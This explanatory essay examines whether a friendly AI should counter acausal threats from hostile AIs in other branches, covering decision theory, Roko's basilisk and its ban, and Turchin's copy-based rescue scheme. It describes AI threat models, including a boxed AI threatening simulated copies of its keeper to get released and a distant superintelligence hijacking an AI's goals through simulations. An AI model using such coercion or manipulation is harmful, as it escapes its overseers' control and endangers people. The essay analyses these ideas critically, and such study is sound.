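# Should a Friendly AI Counter Acausal Threats from Hostile AIs in Other Branches?

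## The question and the ideas it rests on

A friendly AI is a hypothetical superintelligent AI that people could trust to promote good ends on its own. Most writing about friendly AI is about how to build one. A smaller part, developed largely on the discussion forum LessWrong, is about how a friendly AI should deal with other powerful AIs, including some so remote that no signal could ever pass between them. Some of these remote AIs might be hostile, meaning that they would harm beings a friendly AI cares about, either for leverage or as an end in itself. The question is whether a friendly AI should do anything about the threats these AIs might make.

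An acausal threat is a conditional plan to do harm, meant to sway an agent that can learn of the plan only by inferring it. "Acausal" means that the threat works through the agents' predictions of one another, or through similarities in their reasoning, without any physical influence between them.

### A concrete case

Suppose that humanity builds a friendly AI that comes to govern our future. This AI infers that people may have built a worse AI in another branch of history, which split from ours before anyone had built a superintelligence. The other AI now controls its branch, and its goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in any branch. Our AI also infers that the other AI would harm people in its own branch unless ours used some resources, such as a few uninhabited stars, to make paperclips. The other AI has not sent a demand and has no way to send one. Should our AI give up the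 stars?

Nothing passes between the branches. The hostile AI gains from our AI's compliance only because its goal covers our branch as well as its own. An AI that cared only about paperclips within its reach would gain nothing from paperclips made in our branch. The hostile AI can find out whether our AI complies only by predicting how our AI reasons, and whether any AI could predict another that well from a separate branch is disputed.

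### What a friendly AI would care about

A threat works only if its target cares about the threatened harm. Whether a friendly AI would care about harm in another branch depends on its goal. The best-known proposal for that goal is in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who also founded LessWrong. He wanted the AI to act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who hands him box A does what he asked without giving him what he wanted. "Extrapolated" means going from what people ask for to what they would ask for if they knew better. "Coherent" adds the requirement that the AI act where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree.

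An AI with this goal would care about people in other branches if humanity would on reflection, which seems fairly likely. As LessWrong's article on acausal trade notes, people care about strangers in distant countries and the suffering of those who died long ago, though they can do nothing for the dead and often little for the strangers. If the AI shares this kind of concern, a hostile AI in another branch could try to influence it by threatening people there.

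### Branches and copies

The branches come from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) explains that, on this view, every possible outcome of a quantum experiment occurs, each in a different world. At any moment, a world has a single past and many futures. An Everett branch is one of these histories, and it exists alongside the others without interacting with them. Each branch has a measure, a weight that works much like a probability, though people in a branch of small measure feel no less real. Yudkowsky linked branches to AI in passing in 2004, when he remarked that the versions of Fred in different Everett branches would probably write different AIs.

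Another idea is self-locating uncertainty, which means not knowing which of several indistinguishable copies you are, or which of several indistinguishable places you are in. Suppose that overnight someone makes 1,000 exact copies of you, and each wakes in a room just like yours with all of your memories. You could know every detail of the procedure and still not know which of the 1,001 people you are. If you spread your belief evenly, you give yourself a 1 in 1,001 chance, or about 0.1%, of being the original.

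The philosopher Adam Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, defended the even split and showed how a threat can exploit it. A villain on a moon base that his enemies cannot attack learns that they have made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and that they will harm the duplicate unless it surrenders. The duplicate reads the same message and has the same experiences as the villain. Elga concluded that the villain ought to surrender because he cannot tell which of the two he is.

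Elga also tried to prove that the even split is the only rational one, but this argument is weaker. He used a case in which a coin with a 10% chance of heads is tossed, and the original wakes up if it lands heads, the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga held that whoever wakes should still put the chance of heads at 10%. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, replied that this is true only for someone who already considers the two identities equally likely. By their formula, a person who began 90% confident of being the original should, on waking, raise the chance of heads from 10% to 50%. They still regard the even split as a reasonable default and agree that the villain should surrender, but they argue that rationality does not require the split. A distant AI that relied on it might therefore face a target that reasons differently.

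### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

How could one agent's choice bear on another's without any contact? The usual illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without communicating, to cooperate or to defect. An article on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, gives these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
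| You cooperate | $10 each | $0 for you, $15 for the other |
| You defect | $15 for you, $0 for the other | $1 each |

Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of you, in a separate room, facing the same choice. If you follow causal decision theory, you choose the act with the best causal effects. You reason that your choice cannot affect what your copy does. If your copy cooperates, you get $15 by defecting and $10 by cooperating. If your copy defects, you get $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so you defect. Your copy reasons the same way, and you each leave with $1.

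Logical decision theories treat a choice as the output of a procedure that others may also run or predict. An agent that follows one reasons that the procedure gives the same output in both rooms, so two of the four outcomes in the table cannot occur. That leaves $10 each or $1 each, and the agent cooperates. Yudkowsky (2010) set out the earliest of the three main versions in *Timeless Decision Theory*. The cryptographer Wei Dai then developed updateless decision theory, which in its standard form selects a policy, a plan of what to do on each possible observation, instead of a single act. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) presented the third in *Functional Decision Theory* and applied it to the same dilemma with a psychological twin, with larger sums of $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect.

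Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that cooperation against a copy does not by itself favour the logical theories. Evidential decision theory, under which one chooses the act one would be gladdest to learn one had done, also leads to cooperation here. Defenders of causal decision theory do not deny that the cooperators end up richer. In a closely related puzzle, a predictor fills a box with money only for people it expects to leave a second box behind. Defenders of causal decision theory respond that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality. Philosophers have not settled this dispute.

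The link can hold between an agent and an accurate model of it, even if the model is not an exact copy. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two to calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, and their designs may differ, but anyone who sees one add 6,288 and 1,048 and display 7,336 can be fairly sure what the other will display for the same sum. Errors in the model weaken the link without destroying it. So an agent that can predict another well enough is linked to it somewhat as a copy would be.

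Acausal trade builds on this. Two agents each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. LessWrong gives separate parts of an Everett multiverse as one setting for it. Unlike in the game against a copy, each agent must first infer some probability that a suitable partner exists, and it can weight its effort accordingly. Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* gives an example close to the case above. One superintelligence wants to protect all sentient beings, and another, in a different universe, wants paperclips. The paperclip-maker spares a small civilisation it would otherwise have destroyed, and in exchange its counterpart turns an uninhabited star into paperclips.

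### How the same link could carry a threat

A small change turns that trade into extortion. Without the trade, the paperclip-maker would have destroyed the civilisation for its own reasons, and the deal leaves both sides better off than if neither had considered the other. Suppose instead that the paperclip-maker planned to harm the civilisation only because a distant AI would mind. The distant AI would then be worse off than if the paperclip-maker had never considered it.

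GreaterWrong illustrates how an acausal threat works with an example, which it uses to explain a 2010 post by a LessWrong user, Roko. Alice lives before Bob and knows his source code exactly. Bob is programmed to do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice can read this in the code, so she learns of the threat before Bob exists. If she is certain that he will exist, she seems to have a reason to pay.

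If Bob follows causal decision theory, he will see that Alice has already paid or failed to pay by the time he acts, so punishing her would be a waste. Alice can see this too by reading his code, so she ignores him. If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he may reason differently, because Alice in effect has a copy of his decision procedure in her head and foresees whatever he decides to do if she refuses. The two players in the prisoner's dilemma are linked in the same way, though they are in separate rooms, while Alice and Bob act at different times. The link would also hold between agents in different branches if each knew enough about the other. The example simply assumes that Alice has this knowledge.

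### When a threat pays

A threat costs something to make, so a hostile AI would need a reason to think it worthwhile. The condition below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. Let p be the probability that the target complies, g the threatener's gain if it does, c the cost of carrying out the threat if it does not, and m the cost of modelling the target closely enough to threaten it at all. The threat pays when

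p × g > (1 − p) × c + m.

If g = 10, c = 2 and m = 1, the condition becomes 10p > 2(1 − p) + 1, which simplifies to 12p > 3, so p must exceed 1/4. If the target has an even chance of complying, the threatener expects to gain 5 and lose 2, made up of 1 from carrying out the threat half the time and 1 from modelling. If the target is certain to refuse, the threatener gains nothing and loses 3.

The threshold falls as the stakes rise. If g is 1,000 and the costs stay the same, p need only exceed about 0.3%. The threshold also falls if the threatener can bluff. A bluffer never means to carry out the harm, so c is zero and p need only exceed 1/10. But a bluff works only if the target fails to see through it, and a target that can predict the threatener well enough to notice the threat might well notice the bluff too. The condition also assumes that the threatener commits itself before it knows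 whether the target will comply. A threatener that could predict this perfectly would threaten only targets that were going to comply, so it would never incur c.

All this applies only to a threatener, a hostile AI that does harm to gain compliance and would rather not have to. An AI with reversed values wants the harm for its own sake, so it would go ahead even if p were zero. Refusing every demand therefore removes a threatener's motive but not that of an AI with reversed values. LessWrong writers also use the phrase "utility function inverter" for an agent that threatens to bring about the opposite of what its target values in order to apply pressure. Despite the name, such an agent is a threatener. Mixed cases are possible. An AI that enjoyed the harm might still give it up for something it wanted more, and dealing with it would then be more like a trade.

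### Three routes of pressure

In the opening case, the hostile AI threatened people in its own branch. This is the simplest kind of threat, since the victims already exist and the hostile AI doesn't need to make copies of anyone. It works only on a friendly AI that cares about people it can never reach.

A hostile AI could also make copies of our people and threaten to harm the copies. If its branch split from ours recently, it might have records of many of the same people. A friendly AI might care about the copies as it would about anyone else, or the people themselves might give in because they could not tell whether they were copies. Slate Star Codex recounts a version of this threat from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI confined to a computer tells its keeper that it is running a million conscious copies of him and will harm them unless he lets it out. If the keeper is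 equally likely to be the original or any one of the copies, his chance of being the original is one in 1,000,001. Armstrong's AI can tell its keeper about the copies, but people in a different branch from the AI would have to work out for themselves that the copies exist, which is much harder.

The remaining route affects the friendly AI itself. In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Yudkowsky describes a distant superintelligence that runs many copies of our AI, or of AIs like it, until ours concludes that it is probably a simulation too. If our AI's goal is to do what its programmers want, it might identify them as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. Once it believes it is in a simulation, the most likely cause of those keystrokes is whatever the distant AI has put there. Yudkowsky expects the attack to succeed by default if our AI reasons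 about the causes of what it senses, expects distant superintelligences to use logical decision theories and to care what happens in our part of the universe, and has a goal that depends on beliefs about its surroundings that an outsider could distort in this way.

In this scenario, our own AI's model of the distant one directly causes the damage. With a modest amount of computing, the distant AI could gain control of everything our AI would otherwise have governed. Yudkowsky adds that it would do even better if our AI came to expect the simulations and nobody ever had to run them. The target may be able to respond with the same tactic. Elga noticed that his villain could fill the base beforehand with hundreds of his own duplicates, each due to suffer if it *did* surrender. His enemies could then make thousands, and he could make millions. Elga was uncomfortable with a theory on which the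 fate of the Earth might depend on such a race.

### Four answers

Writers on the subject have given four answers, and Yudkowsky has voiced some version of each. The first is that a friendly AI should counter the threats by cancelling out their effects, so that no distant AI has anything to gain by making them. The second is that it should only adopt a refusal policy, which means never giving a threatener what it demands, however bad the consequences in a particular case. The third is that it should avoid modelling hostile minds in the first place. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends this for any AI unless its makers are extremely confident in its values and robustness. The fourth is that it can dismiss the problem, because the knowledge and incentives that a working acausal threat would require are very unlikely to occur together.

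## The 2010 dispute that raised the question

Three of these answers appear in one angry comment that Yudkowsky posted on LessWrong in July 2010. He was replying to Roko's argument about a different question, what a friendly AI might do to the people who helped bring it about.

### Roko's post

Roko was a prolific and respected contributor to the site. He was also an intern at the Singularity Institute, according to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a wiki sharply critical of LessWrong. The institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, hoped to build a friendly AI guided by coherent extrapolated volition.

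On 22 July Roko posted about what he called the altruist's burden. He argued that people who give most of their money to the most effective charities do a lot of good but suffer socially. Their friends find them weird, potential partners may choose someone else, and others think less of them because they have little money left for status symbols.

The next day he posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". It became famous for its warning about a possible future AI that is benevolent and follows coherent extrapolated volition. More than 150,000 people die every day, and such an AI could save many of them, so it would want to have been built sooner. If people in its past foresaw that it would punish those who did too little, they might do more. Roko suggested that the AI might therefore have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about existential risks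 (dangers that could destroy humanity or ruin its future) and gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them.

The people at risk were those already trying to help, or perhaps the less generous half of them, while people who ignored the problem would have nothing to fear. Giving more out of fear would not protect them, because people who reason that way can be influenced by threats, which gives the AI more reason to threaten them. Roko called this unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian".

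The argument has the same structure as the Alice and Bob example, with the donors in Alice's position and the AI in Bob's. Everything happens in a single history, so the argument doesn't require other branches.

The punisher in Roko's post was thus the friendly AI itself, and he meant this as an objection to the design. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a later LessWrong post, recounts that a commenter pointed out that such threats would sooner lead a mob to storm the institute's gates than bring in donations. Roko agreed: "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted the institute to replace coherent extrapolated volition with a goal that ruled out negative incentives for people who were reducing existential risk. He argued that we should not build such an AI because it would punish us, but many later readers thought he was arguing that we should help build it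 to avoid punishment.

Other branches come into the post in two places, one of which is the trick in its title. Roko proposed that a worried donor firmly commit to giving any lottery winnings to AI research, then buy a ticket. If the many-worlds interpretation is right, he reasoned, some version of the donor wins in some Everett branch and makes an enormous donation, and this would count as keeping the donor's side of the bargain. A commenter asked whether he was really doing this, and he answered "sure".

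The trick works only on an AI that cares whether the donor gives a fortune in some branches, however small their measure. An AI that weighted branches by their measure would have little reason to be satisfied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $1 ticket wins $10 million in branches that make up one part in 20 million of the total measure. The donor's average gift, weighted by measure, is then 50 cents.

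The other place bears more directly on hostile AIs. *Roko's basilisk* lists "acausal trade with unFriendly AIs in other Everett branches" as part of Roko's scheme, but it does not explain what the two sides would exchange. On LessWrong, "unfriendly" meant only that nobody had shown an AI to be friendly, so the word covered AIs indifferent to people as well as those that would harm them for leverage. On this account, Roko treated AIs in other branches as possible trading partners. The threat in his post came from the friendly AI in our own future.

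### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered in the comments on 24 July, according to the reference list of *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, a journal article that treats the affair as a kind of implicit religion. He called Roko an idiot and wrote much of the comment in capitals. He also changed the subject to superintelligences in general, especially "distant" ones, that might consider blackmail, his word for making threats. He did not say how distant, and nothing in his reasoning excludes AIs in other branches.

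Yudkowsky began by telling people not to think in detail about blackmailing AIs because, he said, that was the *only* thing that could give the AIs a reason to carry out a threat. If nobody on Earth has a detailed idea of what a distant AI would do, the AI gains nothing by doing it. He also doubted that anyone foolish enough to try would know enough to succeed, and he wasn't sure that he knew enough himself. This doubt is an early hint of the view that the whole problem can be dismissed.

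Yudkowsky then proposed a rule for dealing with distant AIs, which was to engage in every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore every attempt at blackmail. He saw this as an "obvious equilibrium", a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone. Nobody bothers to blackmail people who are known to refuse, so they lose nothing by refusing. He had no proof, and said that a formal one would have to wait for a better worked-out version of timeless decision theory. His own paper on the theory had put off giving a formal algorithm. In the meantime, he advised people not to think about blackmailers.

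He did not rule out acausal trade. He wrote that if any of it was worth doing, it was "exactly the sort of thing you leave up to an FAI" (a friendly AI). People did not need to work out the terms of a trade with a distant superintelligence, and trying to do so could expose them to threats.

Finally, Yudkowsky wrote that "we probably also have" the friendly AI cancel out the impact of anyone moved by true rather than imagined blackmail, so that no superintelligence would have a motive to engage in it. Suppose a real threat from a distant AI leads someone to spend money on what that AI wants. A friendly AI built later would undo the effect. If the distant AI could predict this, it would have nothing to gain from the threat. The limit to "true" blackmail makes sense because giving in to an imaginary threat rewards nobody, so there is no threatener to discourage. Yudkowsky gave the idea a single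 sentence and did not explain what the cancelling would involve.

That sentence turned a question about people into a question about a friendly AI. Roko had asked what donors should fear and which AI they should refuse to build. Yudkowsky told people not to think about it and to leave the rest to the AI. The AI can't avoid thinking about it so easily, because to judge which trades are worth making and which threats are real, it would presumably have to model distant AIs in some detail, which he had told people never to do. He evidently believed that a friendly AI could do this safely, but the comment does not explain why.

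He did not accept that Roko's punisher could be friendly. Threats and punishment of this kind go against common human values, so he thought an AI acting on humanity's extrapolated wishes would not use them. He barely mentioned this in 2010, so many readers assumed that he was frightened by Roko's own scenario.

### The ban

Yudkowsky ended the comment by saying that he was banning the post, both to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive. *Roko's basilisk* reports that he deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours of the post's appearance. He left a notice in its place saying that the original had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He added that this alone would justify removing it, even if every idea in it turned out to be false, as he hoped.

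The ban lasted until 2015. Some users resented it, and one threatened to make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely each time a moderator censored a post, by sending right-wing bloggers emails that might encourage harmful regulation. Others took the threat seriously, but Yudkowsky did not give in. Roko deleted everything he had written and left. He came back briefly a few months later to say he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas, and he put the chance of harm at about 1 in 500.

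The name "Roko's basilisk" also dates from after the deletion. A commenter on the original post had compared Roko's idea to an image in David Langford's 1988 story *BLIT* that harms anyone who looks at it. Langford had named the image after the basilisk, a mythical reptile that kills with a glance, and by early 2011 a LessWrong user had given Roko's idea the same name.

In 2014 Yudkowsky explained on Reddit that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko because he was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would harm its readers had immediately published it. He said he had never thought Roko's scenario might be correct. It was obvious to him that no AI following coherent extrapolated volition would behave that way, so he had automatically passed over that part and thought about the whole family of similar scenarios. He worried that somebody might repair one of them so that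 the known objections no longer applied. He thought reading about them could do nobody any good, so it was wrong to expose people to them, however unlikely they were to work. He regretted not making this clear at the time, and he has called removing the post "a huge mistake".

He gave this explanation four years later, but it fits what he wrote in 2010. In his original comment, he wrote about blackmailers in general and never endorsed Roko's claim about the friendly AI. The notice that replaced the post also expressed hope that the post's ideas were false.

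### What outsiders concluded

The ban drew attention to the argument and kept the people who had rejected it from explaining why. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the episode to RationalWiki's coverage of LessWrong, describing an idea so terrible that LessWrong had to censor it. "Yes they really do believe that," the editor wrote. The entry grew into a separate article, which was the main source on the affair for several years. Its editors found Roko's reasoning hard to follow and thought he was trying to promote Yudkowsky's project, when he had been criticising it.

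Their version spread. In June 2014 *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, a post on the community site MetaFilter, repeated RationalWiki's wording about readers in distress. The following month the magazine Slate described LessWrong users as "freaked out". The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* likened the argument to Pascal's wager, the case for believing in God because the consequences of wrongly disbelieving are so severe, and wrote that both bets "assume a vengeful Almighty". In 2020 *Explaining Roko’s Basilisk*, a post on Freethought Blogs, still called RationalWiki the definitive source, but it was more careful than most, noting that it was unclear how seriously LessWrong had taken the idea and that only the ban was certain.

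*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* complains that the sites describing the argument as a fundraising device never cited anyone who had used it that way. It puts much of the blame on LessWrong's moderators. It argues that if Yudkowsky thought somebody might repair the argument, he should not have scolded Roko in public, and if he didn't think so, a ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with dangerous information. Some users had little sympathy for Yudkowsky's complaints. In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong discussion of a webcomic that mentioned the basilisk, one of them granted that RationalWiki might have misrepresented the idea, but wrote that Yudkowsky could hardly complain that people learned about it there after he had censored discussion on his own site for years.

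### How many people it troubled

Some people seem to have been badly upset. Roko reported that someone at the Singularity Institute had had terrible nightmares about the possibility of punishment, and Yudkowsky quoted this in his reply. *Roko's basilisk* says that some readers were distressed even though they were fairly sure the idea was silly, and that some LessWrong posters tried to work out how to erase all evidence of themselves so that no future AI could reconstruct them. It also says that some commenters on the original post thought that just reading it had put them in greater danger. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, however, says that commenters promptly rejected Roko's main points. Both accounts could be true, since people can be frightened by an argument they do not accept.

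Better numbers come from a survey of LessWrong's readers and of related communities, which its organisers announced in *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* (2016). It received 3,083 responses, about half of which included an answer to a question about anxiety:

| Have you ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk? | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 142 | 8.8% |
| Yes, but as part of a general tendency to worry | 189 | 11.8% |
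| No | 1,275 | 79.4% |

Even a moment's unease counted as a "yes". For most people the worry seems to have passed quickly. When asked for the longest time they had ever spent worrying about the idea, 711 people chose a few seconds, a minute or an hour, and 93 chose a day or more, including 13 who chose a month or more. These answers do not quite fit the table, since 804 people reported some time spent worrying but only 331 reported any anxiety. Some of them may have counted time spent thinking about the argument without worrying. When asked whether they were currently worried, 29 people said yes and another 60 said they were, but only because they worried about everything.

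Few respondents believed the argument. Of the 1,469 who gave an opinion, 75 (5.1%) called it correct, 339 (23.1%) called it correct but thought its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 1,055 rejected it. The 75 may be an overcount, because eight of them had said earlier in the survey that they had heard of the basilisk but did not know what it was. The answers also show that the ban had led many people to learn about the argument from outsiders, with 314 first reading it on RationalWiki, almost as many as the 323 who had read it in Roko's own post.

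People who had worried about the basilisk were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The survey's organiser suspected that people who worry about AI in general are more likely both to worry about this argument and to donate. The most common donation among those who had worried about the basilisk was $10, which counts against the charge that the institute profited from their fear. Someone who expected punishment for giving less than everything would probably have given more.

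The sample was self-selected, which matters most for measuring distress. People badly hurt by the idea might well have left these communities by 2016 or avoided a survey with a whole section on it. Few participants seem to have skipped that section out of discomfort, since only eight declined to say whether they had heard of the basilisk and then answered the next question, on depression. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence that most of the remaining readers were untroubled, but it is a poor guide to how many people the idea had harmed.

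## The case for countering the threats

In 2010 Yudkowsky wrote one sentence about the idea that a friendly AI should cancel the effects of real blackmail. Other writers, before and after him, proposed bolder measures and gave some of the reasons to act that he left out.

### Why a friendly AI might act

If a friendly AI cares about people in other branches, someone suffering in a branch it can never reach matters to it as much as someone nearby. It would help the person nearby if it could, so it needs a reason not to help the person in the other branch. The most obvious reason would be that it has no way to help, and the countermeasures below are proposed ways it could.

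A refusal policy would do nothing for the victims of an AI with reversed values. In *Back to the Future*, Alexey Turchin, who writes about life extension and risks from AI, describes how such an AI might arise. Its makers set out to build a benevolent AI but mistakenly put a minus sign in its goal where there should be a plus sign. Turchin expects such mistakes to be very rare, but he also assumes that everything possible exists somewhere, so they would still happen in some branches and have real victims.

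The possible harm is also vast. In the forum post *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, a writer named Dawn argues that reducing "s-risks" from AI, meaning risks of suffering on an enormous scale, should take priority over making AI share our values. Dawn would accept a second of extreme suffering only in exchange for about ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300 million, but admits that the figure varies greatly between imagined cases. At that ratio, a one-in-a-million chance of sparing somebody one second of extreme suffering would be worth five minutes of extreme bliss. Dawn estimated a 0.1% to 10% chance that an s-risk would come about by the time the first superintelligence appears or shortly after.

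Dawn was thinking mainly of wars between AIs in the same world. A commenter claimed that the most important s-risk was probably acausal. In the commenter's example, an AI elsewhere blackmails our AI into harming everyone here, and our AI might fail to make the trades with other AIs that would prevent this. Another reader asked, with a smiley, whether the commenter realised how lunatic that sounded. Dawn thought acausal cooperation was important for other reasons but struggled to see how it could affect thinking about s-risks. She preferred to study the ordinary kind of conflict seen throughout history.

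Neither the commenter nor the reader who mocked the ranking gave an argument for their view. The example is stranger than the paperclip case because our own AI would do the harm. The blackmailer would have to want people here to suffer, and it would have to threaten something our AI cared about even more. A friendly AI would be unlikely to agree unless it expected still greater harm elsewhere. An AI indifferent to people would be easier to persuade, since it would lose only resources by harming us. So the claim is more plausible as a reason to make sure our AI is friendly than as a prediction of what would happen to a friendly one.

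Superintelligences might threaten each other even if they are rational. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* pointed to arguments that some rational AIs would not avoid conflict by default. Another noted that there are several incompatible ways to reach a mutually beneficial deal. Two AIs would first have to agree on which one to use, and each might hold out for the one that favoured it. If AIs that can talk to each other might fail at this, AIs in separate branches could too.

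Acting on the argument from vast harm could encourage threats, because the more weight a friendly AI gives to small chances of terrible suffering in distant places, the more a threatener can expect to gain by threatening it. A countermeasure therefore has to reduce the harm without making threats more rewarding.

### Cancelling the threatener's gain

Suppose some people in our branch infer the paperclip-maker's threat before anyone has built a friendly AI, and turn an asteroid into paperclips out of fear. A friendly AI that came to power later could undo this concession by melting the paperclips down.

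The condition for a profitable threat shows how much the friendly AI has to undo. If it undoes a share k of the threatener's gain, the threat pays only when

p × (1 − k) × g > (1 − p) × c + m.

With the earlier invented figures (an even chance of compliance, g = 10, c = 2 and m = 1), this becomes 5 × (1 − k) > 2. The threat stops paying when k reaches 0.6, so the friendly AI can leave 40% of the paperclips alone. Other cases require more:

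| Case | Share of the gain to undo |
|---|---|
| Even chance of compliance | 60% |
| Even chance, and the threatener is bluffing (c = 0) | 80% |
| Certain compliance | 90% |
| Even chance, and the gain is 1,000 instead of 10 | 99.6% |

A friendly AI can resolve never to give in to threats, but it can't make that choice for people who lived before it or for other AIs in its branch. If they are likely to give in, a hostile AI has a reason to threaten them, however firm the friendly AI is. Cancelling the threats removes that reason by taking away the reward, which the friendly AI can't do by refusal alone.

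Undoing a threatener's gains works only where a friendly AI eventually gains control. Suppose people comply in many branches, the threatener's gain from each branch is proportional to its measure, and friendly AIs later arise in half of the branches by measure. Even if those AIs undid everything, the threatener would keep half of its gain. In the first case in the table, the threat stays worthwhile unless the threatener loses more than 60%. Some demands also defeat the method. If a threatener wanted people to build a hostile AI and they did, there might never be a friendly AI to undo it.

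Cancelling can also do terrible harm. A threatener that foresees it can expect to gain nothing from people who comply, so it may carry out the threat anyway, as if they had refused. Like refusal, cancelling makes sense as a standing policy that threateners can predict and that deters them from making threats. If they cannot predict it, the friendly AI may make things worse for the people it wanted to protect.

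Cancelling does not make the friendly AI a threatener if it only undoes what the paperclip-maker gained from the threat. The paperclip-maker ends up no worse off than if it had threatened nobody, apart from the resources it used on the threat. If the friendly AI also destroyed paperclips that would have existed anyway, as a punishment, it would be acting like a threatener, because it would be damaging what another agent values in order to change that agent's behaviour.

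An AI with reversed values has no such gain to cancel, so a friendly AI would have to address the harm directly to help the victims.

### Turchin's salvation algorithm

Turchin proposes to do this with copies. He divides a person's life into "observer-moments", each a brief moment of experience, and relies on self-locating uncertainty, which he calls indexical uncertainty. His "salvation algorithm" works as follows:

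1. A person is suffering in a simulation run by a hostile AI, in a branch that the friendly AI cannot reach.
2. The friendly AI creates 1,000 copies of the person's next moment. Each copy remembers the suffering, but the suffering has stopped or greatly eased.
3. The hostile AI creates one next moment in which the suffering continues. The person now has 1,001 possible next moments and should expect relief with probability 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. (The paper misprints this as 0.999%.)
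4. The friendly AI gives each copy a life that gradually becomes happier. It later merges some of these lives to save computing.
5. The friendly AI repeats the process for the moment of suffering that the hostile AI has just created, and for each one after it.

Turchin claims that the friendly AI changes what the sufferer should expect to experience next, without ever interfering with the hostile AI's simulation, and that this is as good as moving the person somewhere safe. Fewer copies would also work, given time. If the friendly AI made only one relieved copy at each step, the sufferer's chance of still being in the hostile simulation would halve each time, reaching 1 in 1,024 after ten steps.

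All of this depends on Turchin's assumption about personal identity, that your next moment is any moment that remembers your present one, even without a physical connection between them. If you continue only as long as your own brain does, the friendly AI has created 1,000 new people who remember suffering, while the original person goes on suffering. A reader of Turchin's earlier forum post, *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, objected that they would take no comfort in the happiness of people who had once been just like them. Turchin replied that this was a reasonable view of identity and that he did not completely endorse his own. In the paper, he suggests that someone unsure about the philosophy could still give the method a 10–50% chance of working.

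He also argues that s-risks depend on almost the same assumptions as the cure. This is partly right, because if a copy of you would not be you, you have no selfish reason to fear what a hostile AI might do to it. But the people who already live in the hostile AI's branch can suffer no matter which theory of identity is correct, so the cure could fail for them while the harm remained.

Turchin also assumes the even split between copies, which Elga defended and which Azhar and colleagues thought reasonable but not compulsory. He notes that when copies are in different Everett branches, the number in each branch must also be multiplied by that branch's measure. If the friendly AI's branch had a thousandth of the measure of the hostile AI's branch, 1,000 relieved copies would give the sufferer only an even chance of relief. He therefore assumes that friendly AIs are far more common than hostile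 ones and have perhaps a million times the computing resources. He admits that other features of a mind, such as its energy use, might also affect its measure, and he trusts a superintelligence to solve that problem.

Even if Turchin is right about both identity and copies, his proposal doesn't reduce the number of moments of suffering, because every moment that the hostile AI creates still occurs. In his first version, the friendly AI increased the number by copying the suffering moment itself 1,000 times before relieving it. One reader suggested that something had gone terribly wrong if the way to prevent s-risks was to simulate huge numbers of people suffering. Turchin changed the algorithm so that the friendly AI creates only the moment *after* the suffering, which removes the extra suffering.

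Whether the revised version does any good depends on what a friendly AI should care about. If it wants to reduce total suffering, it gains nothing from the relieved copies as such, and one critic argued that it might as well create happy people with no connection to the victims. Turchin conceded that a total utilitarian, who adds up the welfare of all moments, would see no difference in the suffering, but he replied that the victims would care a great deal about having a way out. His reply has some force, because unending pain does seem worse than the same number of painful moments scattered among many lives. But it requires the friendly AI to care about how moments join into lives and to accept Turchin's theory of what joins them.

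The number of lives required is another problem. If a moment lasts a second and each relieved copy goes on to live a full life, ten minutes of suffering would require 600,000 lives, or 1,000 for each second. Turchin suggests treating only unbearable suffering, acting every two seconds if people can bear it for that long, and making one copy at a time. Together these changes would reduce the number to 300.

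The friendly AI does not know who the victims are, so Turchin proposes that it generate minds at random and share the work with friendly AIs in other branches, each taking a random part, until together they have covered every possible sufferer. He expects this to use most of the available matter in every universe where friendly AIs exist. He acknowledges that they could have used the same resources to create much happier people, and that the AIs' expansion might prevent alien civilisations from arising. In the forum discussion he suggested capping the resources each AI spends, but a cap would also limit how many people each AI could help.

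The method does not depend on why a hostile AI does harm, so it would apply equally to the victims of a threatener and of an AI with reversed values. If it worked, it would also weaken a threatener's position, because the friendly AI would have less to fear from harm it could relieve. It might not trouble an AI with reversed values, because an AI that simply wants suffering to occur still gets what it wants. The friendly AI does not become a threatener, because it makes no demands and harms nobody for leverage.

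A hostile AI could use the same technique to bring people back, by making even more copies of them in its own simulations. Turchin calls the resulting contest an acausal war. He gives two reasons to think the friendly side would win. Hostile AIs might be unable to cooperate because they are evil for different reasons, or they might have millions of times less measure than the friendly AIs combined. But he says a hostile AI could still succeed by choosing one person at random and spending all the resources of its observable universe on that person. The friendly AIs would know that it had chosen somebody but not whom, so they would have to spread their resources over everyone.

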